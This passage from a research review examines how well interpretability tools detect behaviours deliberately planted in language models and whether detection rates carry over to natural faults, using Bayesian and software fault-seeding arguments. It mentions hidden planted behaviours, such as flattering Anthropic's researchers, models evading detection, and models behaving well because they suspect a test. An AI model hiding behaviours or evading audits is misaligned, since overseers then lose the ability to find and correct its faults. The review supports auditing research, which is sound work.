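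The negative results also have a weakness, because the researchers used sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools made for the original Gemma model without adapting them to the fine-tuned versions. They tried mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the models closer to the original, but the sparse autoencoder still did about as well as the examples alone. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also compares tools on original and retrained versions of the car-buying models.

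The agent may fail to use some of the information a tool provides. To see how much a better agent could achieve, Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent try to improve the original for about 25 hours. The coding agent tested 78 versions, including many that used sparse autoencoders, attention weights or probes. The best version scored 82.7% on car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and its lead in the other two settings was 1.4 points. It still relied on relevance patching, combined with explanations from the model and simple candidate rules that a program derived from the ten examples. This makes it less likely that a small change to the instructions would make the failed tools work, though a single search can't rule it out.

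The agents also couldn't choose their own examples. An auditor with access to a model usually can, and could change one field of a car at a time, which is the kind of direct test Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Testing ten fields this way takes only 11 queries, although it can miss a field that matters only for other cars. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their queries as a next step. Until someone tries that, Pando can't show whether relevance patching would still help an auditor who can choose queries.

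## Do results on planted faults carry over to natural ones?

Researchers trained Pando's decision rules and AuditBench's hidden behaviours into models on purpose. An auditor of a deployed model is looking for faults that arose by accident during training on varied data. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how a fault got into a model makes a large difference to how easily a tool reveals it, so detection rates measured on planted faults may not be a good guide for this auditor.

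### Traces of narrow training

Most planted faults come from narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training data concerns one topic or behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues showed that such fine-tuning often leaves a mark on the model's activations even on unrelated text.

They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts. At the middle layer, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

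δⱼ = average over texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j. They interpreted δ mainly with Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and records which tokens the model then predicts. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request, such as one for a joke about a barista and a physicist. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced tokens such as "stocks" and "investments", and the steered model answered the joke request by writing about high-growth shares.

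The team tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator agent that had the activation results and could ask five questions identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that had only ordinary answers did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 for its descriptions of 30% of the models and the second for 1%. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the agent with the activation results worked this out without asking any questions.

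These success rates may not apply to natural faults, because ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left few or no traces of this kind. The traces were weaker but still partly detectable in models for images and text that another team had adapted to broader subject areas.

#### Why the traces form

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its error by representing cake all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the part of the change that lies along δ:

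h′ = h(fine-tuned) − P[h(fine-tuned) − h(original)], with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

P picks out the component along δ, so h′ matches the original model in that direction and the fine-tuned model in every other direction. If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. All three models tested got worse on the fine-tuning data, and two got better on ordinary text. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing activations in almost any direction did some harm.

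Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces substantially, even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts, the agents' average grades never exceeded 2. But mixing sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the level of the original model at the lowest ratio, and the model also learned the false facts less well. A tool can therefore do worse on such a model partly because the planted behaviour is weaker.

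### The Model Organism Lottery

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by matching how often their models showed each behaviour. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

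Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model, using DPO, example chats or synthetic documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats the preference-training stage of OLMo's original development with less than 2.5% of the data changed to favour the behaviour. For the cake model, integrated DPO used about 378,000 examples, while training on synthetic documents alone used 960.

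The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. In the OLMo models, the false cake facts appeared in 23–31% of relevant answers, the preference for Italian food in 9–15%, and submarines in 75–81%. This produced 61 trained models.

They made another 96 models by distillation. A "teacher" with the behaviour answered a set of prompts, and a "student" built from the other base model learned from those answers. Most of the teachers were the trained models, while the rest were only instructed to show the behaviour.

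#### Which versions the tools could read

The team tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. In the main tests, the team applied each tool to the difference between the model and its predecessor.

Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time on the trained models and 16.3% of the time on students of trained teachers. Students of DPO-trained teachers were the hardest, at 5.6%, while students of teachers trained on example chats averaged 28.9%. Integrated DPO models averaged 10.8% and had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for both activation oracles and steering, with every behaviour and both base models.

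Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data is stylistically odd. A student model trained only on a model organism's normal-sounding answers may acquire the behaviour without the oddity. If they are right, some of a tool's success on model organisms comes from detecting unusual training data, which a natural fault might not involve.

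No training method was consistently the easiest to read. The table shows how much of the logit lens's probability fell on tokens related to the behaviour, using the best of three layers in the OLMo models.

| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
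| Example chats, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Example chats, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.1% | Excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

Training on documents gave the highest score for cake facts, integrated DPO for Italian food, and example chats for submarines. The researchers excluded the document-trained submarine models because an agent could already detect the behaviour in their ordinary answers. Many of the low scores are no higher than noise. The integrated DPO model's lead on Italian food is also doubtful because it comes from the middle layer, where the scores for that behaviour are at or below the noise level, according to an appendix.

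Changing the base model left the ranking of the training methods largely the same for Italian food but altered it for cake facts. The source of the training data also mattered. Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were harder to read than those trained on adapted real ones, although both showed the behaviour about equally often. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods. However, the team tested this only on cake facts, which were hard to read in most versions.

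#### Why mixing had no consistent effect

When behaviour was matched, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the activation oracles' success in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that mixing in such data reliably weakens the traces.

How the two teams matched their models may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples fixed when they added web text, which sometimes left the behaviour weaker. Szablewski and colleagues trained until the behaviour was equally strong, which often took more examples. Their mixed DPO model for cake facts saw about 13,500 examples, half of them unrelated, while the unmixed one saw about 2,700. The extra training on cake facts may have restored some of the trace that mixing removed. But the teams also used different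 tools and models, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### Does damage to the model predict what a tool will find?

Models matched on how often they show a behaviour can still differ in other ways. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace point to two of the Lottery's cake models that showed the behaviour equally often. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself.

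They propose checking every model organism against its original for lost abilities and unnatural output. Their four main measures are:

- its score on a general-knowledge exam;
- the quality of its chat answers, as rated by a language model;
- how easily a language model can tell its reasoning on maths problems from the original's;
- how many of the tokens that Patchscope produces from the activation difference reveal the planted behaviour.

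The team applied these measures to 80 of Pando's car-buying models, then used DPO to train new models on the same rules. The released models had about 86% of the original model's chat quality, and the new ones had about 94%. A judge, who would be right 50% of the time by guessing, could distinguish the released models' reasoning from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the new ones.

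They then repeated Pando's test with nine methods of working out the rule. The logit lens's accuracy improved most in the models that recovered the most general knowledge and chat quality. Together, the four measures explained 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, beyond what the number of fields in the rule explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link that depended on a few individual models. The other seven methods showed no link that survived correction for multiple tests.

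Among the released models alone, higher ability scores went with better rule recovery for every language-model agent, including one that had only the ten examples and no tool. This may be because easier rules take less damaging training to plant and are also easier to work out from examples. Comparing two models with the same rule avoids this problem, so the logit lens result is stronger evidence.

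Wang and colleagues found a similar link in 19 of the Lottery's models. The logit lens did better on models closer to their base, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for chat quality.

#### Does this conflict with the Lottery?

The Lottery found that more realistic training often makes a behaviour harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens works better on models that have changed less. These results are compatible if they describe two kinds of realism. Integrated DPO makes the training process realistic by surrounding the behaviour with a lot of ordinary data, whereas the validation measures assess whether the finished model still behaves normally. Narrow training could make a behaviour easier to read by leaving a trace of its topic, but harder by damaging the model.

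Another possibility is that the tools respond differently. The Lottery's evidence about integrated DPO comes mainly from activation oracles and steering, while the new correlations are for the logit lens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the integrated submarine model also had the lowest logit-lens score of the five in the table.

The correlation in the Lottery's models could also come from differences between the three behaviours. The logit lens found far more in the submarine models than in the cake models. The submarine models may also have been damaged less, since every fine-tuning method in the table used fewer examples for submarines than for cake facts. Together, these differences would produce a correlation across all 19 models even if damage made no difference within any one behaviour. Among the submarine models, one trained on example chats has the highest logit-lens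 score, although Wang and colleagues found that DPO preserved abilities better.

A third set of models suggests that the link between damage and readability isn't stable. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One bias made the model choose rheumatoid arthritis for women, another made it recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it favour low doses for Asian patients. They kept 163 models in which the bias appeared reliably when it should and rarely otherwise.

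For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens produced more relevant tokens in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender and age biases, it produced fewer in models with better chat quality (correlations of −0.40 and −0.49). So an auditor who knew how damaged a model was still wouldn't know whether to expect more or fewer relevant tokens from the lens.

These studies are all correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Their own training method could provide a better test. It merges a fine-tuned model with its original by averaging their weights:

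W = (1 − q)W(original) + qW(fine-tuned)

In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 didn't make the bias appear less often. Lowering it further restored more of the lost abilities but weakened the bias. By varying q within the range where the behaviour stays equally strong, researchers could change the amount of damage without changing the training data.

#### What predicted success in the medical audits

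How often a model mentioned its bias was a better predictor of whether a black-box audit would succeed. When models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. The black-box agent, which could only question the models, did best on race and worst on age. Across all the models, the correlation between mentioning the bias and a successful audit was 0.79.

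The value of white-box tools also depended on the bias. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders all helped the agent find the race bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. In one case, a steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The agent then investigated whether the model associated bipolar disorder with lithium too readily, and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

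Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, merging towards the original model, and leaving out general chat data, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In the medical models, chat data gave the reasoning recognisable habits of style, such as frequent bullet points. There was also little trace of the bias for chat data to remove, because in every type of model trained without it, on average at least 98.9% of the Patchscope tokens were unrelated to the bias. Narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace, so developers should check for one before trying to remove it.

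### Tools on behaviours that nobody planted

These experiments all use planted behaviours. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE, an automated method for explaining unexpected behaviour in ordinary models. It finds the behaviour first, then tests possible causes by editing the prompt.

The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator agent looks for surprising answers, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). It said randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the two inputs "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the model had misread the function because of the original names.

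For each edit, the researchers wrote a claim that it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To allow for chance variation, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth testing.

A second agent then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also make up to five requests to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three types of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

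| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini significantly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more requests, showing results for more tokens and having another AI model improve the instructions overnight didn't help either.

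#### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most repeated what the agent could already see in the conversation. Adding these clues to the agent's predictions raised the score by 0.001.

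The outputs did change the agent's answers. The natural-language autoencoder made the agent more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. The agent's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

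Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast with auditing games. A planted behaviour often appears in the activations as something absent from the prompt. For example, when a model hides a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that nobody has mentioned. In a natural case like randomNum, the cause is already in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know which of the visible features matters.

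#### A change of task as well as of fault

CHIVE's result doesn't isolate the effect of using natural behaviours, because the task changed too. In CHIVE, the agent only has to judge a proposed cause, not discover the behaviour. Pando's task was also about causes, and similar tools failed there even though researchers had planted the rules. The change of task could therefore explain much of the failure in CHIVE.

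The choice of tools and behaviours also limits the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and direct changes to activations, since these would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. They also didn't test relevance patching, the most successful tool in Pando. They kept only behaviours that were frequent and had a clear cause, so the result is little evidence about rare faults or those with several causes.

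Predicting the edit's effect has no practical value in itself, since anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see. The test stands in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The blog post about CHIVE says that Anthropic often uses such tools for its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated and may be represented more clearly in the activations. The post recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like this one. It also notes that most case studies in system cards don't show what an auditor could have learned from the transcript alone.

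#### Could the tools suggest causes instead?

A tool that can't confirm a cause might still suggest one that nobody had considered. This happened with an unplanted fault when descriptions from natural-language autoencoders led researchers to the mistranslated training data behind Claude's Russian answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was necessary in that case and in three others from the same paper. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One of the models, Opus 4.5, did worst on the Russian answers, where it put the published cause first in only 3 of 10 attempts.

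This weakens the case for using the tools to suggest explanations of a behaviour someone has already noticed and described. It doesn't apply to searching thousands of conversations for a behaviour nobody has noticed, which CHIVE didn't test.

#### Training on natural behaviours

CHIVE's data can also show whether learning from natural behaviours helps with planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, then tested it on prompts with added hints, such as the user's opinion about who was wrong in a dispute. Before training, it nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. For hints about exam answers, the figures were 83% and 53%, so false alarms were much more common with that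 kind of hint.

Qwen3-8B was probably not examining its internal state when it predicted its own behaviour on other natural cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted that behaviour just as well.

### Which transfers have researchers tested?

| Transfer | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To another behaviour | Three behaviours in the Lottery and three medical biases | The easiest training method to read changed, and steering helped on one bias but hurt on another |
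| To another training method | The Lottery, with behaviour matched; AuditBench, without matching | Large differences |
| To another architecture | Two models with about a billion parameters | Similar order of methods for one behaviour, different for others |
| From planted to natural | CHIVE, with a different task | No benefit from three tools that had helped in auditing games |

The first three transfers are often unreliable even when both the old and the new fault are planted. A developer can therefore test a tool on several versions of the same behaviour, including integrated and distilled ones, and report the worst result as well as the average. The worst result would give a more cautious estimate for natural faults, but the tool could still do worse on them. The Lottery's models are small and their behaviours harmless. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training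 to be even harder to detect.

Testing whether results carry over from planted faults to natural ones requires changing only the origin of the fault. Researchers could give an agent the same kind of claims about prompt edits for planted and natural behaviours, matching the behaviours on how often they occur and how well the agent predicts them from the conversation alone. If a tool helped only with the planted behaviours, that would be good evidence that its success depends on how researchers plant faults.

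## How much does it count when a tool finds nothing?

Suppose an auditor knows a tool's detection rate on planted faults, runs the tool on a new model and finds nothing. This clean result should lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model is faulty, and Bayes' rule gives the new value. The rule needs the probability of a fault before the audit (the prior, π), the detection rate d and the false alarm rate α:

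P(fault | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models have the fault and the tool's false alarm rate is 5%, the tool correctly passes 855 of the 900 sound models. With a detection rate of 86.6%, it also passes about 13 of the faulty ones, so about 1.5% of the models it passes are faulty. With a detection rate of 35.5%, it passes about 65 faulty models, and that share rises to about 7.0%.

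| Chance of a fault before the audit | After a clean result, 86.6% detection | After a clean result, 35.5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.68% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 12% | 40% |

Both detection rates come from AuditBench and are only illustrative. The higher rate is for scaffolded text completion on the group of models that was easiest to audit, and the lower rate is for chat alone on all 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues told their agent that each model had a planted behaviour and gave it ten guesses. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find may give up sooner. The agent also always had to guess, so it never reported a clean result. The calculation therefore assumes that an auditor would check every guess and reject the wrong ones.

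The 5% false alarm rate is an assumption, because AuditBench doesn't measure one. Counting the agent's wrong guesses wouldn't give a reliable rate. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's existing quirks, so a guess that doesn't match the planted behaviour may still describe a real problem. It isn't safe to assume the rate is zero either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which single neurons in BERT misleadingly appeared to encode a concept.

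The strength of a clean result as evidence depends much less on the tool's false alarm rate than on its detection rate. In the example, raising false alarms from 5% to 50% only increases the chance of a fault after a clean result from 1.5% to 2.9%, although the auditor would then have to investigate half of all sound models. But if a tool flags faulty and sound models equally often, a clean result leaves the prior unchanged.

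#### The size of the fault

A tool's detection rate may be much lower for mild faults than for severe ones. This matters when researchers check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, which would inflate its score. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model does better on the published version of a question than on other versions. The researchers measured the audit's detection rate by adding an advantage of a chosen size to real results and counting how often the audit found it. With 100 questions, it never found an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it found a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time. A clean result from an audit that small is therefore almost no evidence against an advantage of 20 points or less.

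*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) criticises earlier methods for not stating how much contamination they could have detected. It argues that readers can interpret a negative result only if they know the audit's measured sensitivity and how many items it tested. Interpretability auditors could likewise report how often the planted behaviour appeared in the models they used to measure the detection rate.

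### How certain is the detection rate?

Bayes' rule treats the detection rate as known, but researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of planted faults. Suppose a tool finds all 14 faults in a test. Its miss rate in the test is zero, but a tool that misses 19% of faults in the long run would still find all 14 about 5% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out a miss rate of 19% at 95% confidence. For n faults, all of them found, the upper limit M on the miss rate satisfies

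(1 − M)ⁿ = 0.05, so M = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table uses this limit as the miss rate, with a 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Planted faults, all found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 2.2% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 21% for 14 faults and 5% for 60. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for doctors, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. The article warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because no patient in a small group was harmed. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) gives engineers a method for the same problem in manufacturing, when a sample contains no defective items.

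The limit is deliberately pessimistic. Someone who initially considered every miss rate equally likely would expect a miss rate of about 6% after the tool found all 14 faults. But in a sample this small, a single miss would raise the upper limit from 19% to about 30%.

These limits assume that the planted faults are independent and representative of the faults the auditor is worried about. Repeated runs on the same model aren't independent. The 86.6% from AuditBench is based on 224 runs but only 14 models, each with a different behaviour. It is a fairly precise estimate of how the tool performs on those 14 models, but a much less precise one of how it would perform on a new behaviour.

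Testing on similar models also reduces the number of independent results. Suppose researchers plant 15 behaviours in four ways each, and the tool finds the behaviour in all 60 models. If success depends only on the behaviour, the test contains 15 independent results, and the upper limit on the tool's miss rate is 18% rather than the 5% that 60 independent results would give.

The Model Organism Lottery suggests that planted faults can be easier to detect than those that arise in more realistic training. If so, testing a tool on more planted faults makes the estimate of its detection rate more precise, but that estimate could still be too high for faults that arise in more realistic training.

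### Do two clean results count for more than one?

An auditor who doubts one tool can run a second. Suppose each tool misses 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 40%.

With a 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, one clean result leaves a 4.5% chance of a fault. A clean result from a second tool lowers this to 1.9% if the tools are independent, but leaves it at 4.5% if they always return the same result. However, at least one of two independent tools will raise a false alarm on almost 10% of sound models.

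#### Why independence is hard to achieve

Independence is a strong assumption because some faults are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the consequences for software testing. Let a(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i, and b(i) the probability that method B misses it. If the two methods are independent for any given fault, the share of faults that both miss is

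P(both miss) = average of a(i) × b(i) = (average of a)(average of b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In that case, multiplying the two average miss rates underestimates how often both miss a fault.

Suppose a tool misses 10% of easy faults and 70% of hard ones, and half of all faults are hard. It misses 40% on average. Running it twice misses 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, rather than the 16% expected if the two runs were independent. A fault that the first run misses is probably a hard one, so the second run is likely to miss it too. Suppose a second tool misses 70% of the faults that are easy for the first and 10% of those that are hard. Running each tool once misses only 7% of all faults.

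Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating one method never finds more faults than you would expect if the runs were independent, and finds fewer unless every fault is equally hard to find. Two different methods can exceed that expectation. If running method A twice would miss as many faults as running method B twice, running each once misses fewer.

They illustrate this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers took faults that engineers had made in practice and planted eight in each of two programs. To find them, 27 students read the code and 36 tested the program.

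| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, calculated fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The combination was slightly worse than independence predicts in the first program and better in the second. One fault in the second program shows why, since only 15% of the code readers missed it, compared with 94% of the testers. Each student used only one method, so the combined figures were calculated by assuming that the methods miss each fault independently. Sixteen faults are too few to show how often such methods complement each other.

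The type of fault explained some of the difference. Readers missed 70% of the faults involving subroutes, which are labels for permitted train movements, while testers missed 29%. For the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. An auditor who has such rates for each failure class can choose tools that miss different kinds of failure, instead of relying on each tool's average rate.

Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same missile-warning program without discussing it. They ran the 27 resulting programs on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but several programs failed on the same test case far more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed together.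 The likely reason is that people working separately still find the same parts of a problem difficult. That reason also applies to fault-finding tools, though the experiment didn't test them.

#### Tools that read the same activations

Different interpretability tools can rely on the same source of evidence. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read the model's activations on the same 50 prompts, and the first two read them at the same layer. If none of those prompts triggers a planted behaviour, the activations may contain no sign of it, in which case all three tools will miss it.

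This may be why these tools didn't help with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether different prompts would have helped, so the cause is uncertain. But if three of these tools found nothing, that would be weaker evidence than if three tools that used different prompts found nothing.

The user can also cause two tools to miss the same problem. If one agent reads the output of both tools and doesn't recognise a clue in either, both audits fail even though the tools work in different ways. Changing the prompts, the layer or the agent may therefore reduce shared misses more than adding another way of reading the same activations.

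Auditors can measure how much two tools' misses overlap by running both on the same planted faults and counting how many both miss. A moderate sample is enough to distinguish a combined miss rate of 16% from one of 40%, but confirming a very low rate takes a much larger one. If each tool misses 1% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss one fault in 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 planted faults with no shared miss.

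Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make the same objection to claims about extremely reliable software. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Software engineers have also used planted faults to estimate how many natural ones a program contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, attributes this method, called fault seeding, to H. D. Mills. Fault seeding adapts the way biologists count wild animals by releasing marked ones and seeing how many turn up in a later catch.

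Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults in a program. The testers find 10 of them, along with 3 natural faults. They have found half the planted faults, so if natural faults are equally easy to find, the 3 are also about half of the total:

natural faults = natural faults found × planted faults / planted faults found = 3 × 20/10 = 6

About three natural faults should therefore remain. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that natural and planted faults are equally easy to find. If natural faults are half as easy to find, the testers have found only a quarter of them, so the estimated total is 12 and about nine remain. The testers have already found them all if natural faults are twice as easy to find.

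The estimate can be imprecise even when the assumption holds. The 1977 report gives an example of a related method that uses a second tester's findings in place of the planted faults. Each tester finds 25 faults, and 4 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 156, with a 90% confidence interval of 88 to 328.

The formula has another weakness. When the testers find no natural faults, it gives an estimate of zero whether they found 10 of the 20 planted faults or only one. A confidence limit is more informative. With a 50% detection rate, the testers would miss all of four natural faults 6% of the time and all of five 3% of the time. They can therefore rule out five or more natural faults at 95% confidence, but not four.

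#### The assumptions behind seeding

The 1977 report's analysis begins with "the rash assumption that basically the process works". It then discusses how unequal difficulty would distort the estimate. If some faults are hard for every tester to find, the estimate covers only the easier ones and is too low. If two testers use different techniques, they may find few of the same faults, which makes the estimate too high.

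One remedy is to sort the faults by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. In the report's invented example, a program has 1,200 easy faults, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones. The first tester finds some of each, but the second finds no hard ones. The method gives good estimates for the easy and medium groups and "no estimate" for the hard group. An engineer who knows from another source what proportion of all faults are hard can calculate the missing estimate.

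A later textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), calls the assumptions "troubling" and advises against putting much confidence in an estimate of the remaining faults. It says a prediction with known weaknesses is still better than a guess, and recommends comparing several estimates made in different ways.

The chapter also explains why software engineers thought small planted faults could stand in for natural ones. They assumed that competent programmers write almost correct programs, so that many real faults could be fixed with small changes to the code. They also assumed that tests that detect simple faults would usually detect complex ones, which often combine several simple faults. Neither argument transfers easily to AI models. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and there is no obvious reason why a tool that can find a narrowly trained behaviour should find one that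 developed gradually from varied data.

Seeding a model would also raise practical problems. AuditBench plants one behaviour in each model, whereas seeding would require many in a copy of the model under audit. These behaviours could interfere with one another or change how natural faults appear. Cameron's teaching notes, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (2013), also specify that nobody should tell the testers about the planted faults, but an AuditBench agent knows that there is a behaviour to find.

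### Faults that nobody has planted

An auditor usually wants to rule out several classes of fault, and the small risks that remain for each add up. If a model has a 1.5% chance of each of seven independent faults, the chance that it has at least one is about 10%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, similarly calculated that being 95% confident in an argument with seven independent parts requires being about 99.3% confident in each part. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence where it depends on judgements about the future.

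Such calculations need a detection rate, which can be measured only for classes of fault that someone has planted or collected natural examples of. With a 10% prior, a 5% false alarm rate and an unknown detection rate, the chance of a fault after a clean result could be anywhere from zero, if the tool always detects that class, to 10.5%, if it never does. An auditor can use the rate from a similar class, but has to judge which class is similar enough.

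*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model of audits. If the probability of detecting a failure is known, dividing the number of failures found by that probability corrects for the ones missed, as in fault seeding. If the probability is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned the system is. The model also shows that if larger systems are better at evading detection, results can stay the same from one audit to the next while true alignment falls towards zero.

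The first set of AuditBench models had a fault that nobody had planned. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 transcripts from these models for behaviours they had not planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model finished its own answer and then invented a reply from the user. This was almost always a model trained with KTO. An average of 11.2% of the KTO training examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. This bug caused the invented replies and led the researchers to retrain the KTO models.

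In the worst-affected model, retraining cut the rate of responses flagged for invented replies from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few still flagged were false positives. The scan found a common fault that was easy to recognise in the text, but one success doesn't show how often the scan would detect other accidental faults. The researchers acknowledge that their later checks can't rule out subtler faults.

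## How should a safety case use a tool that covers only some failures?

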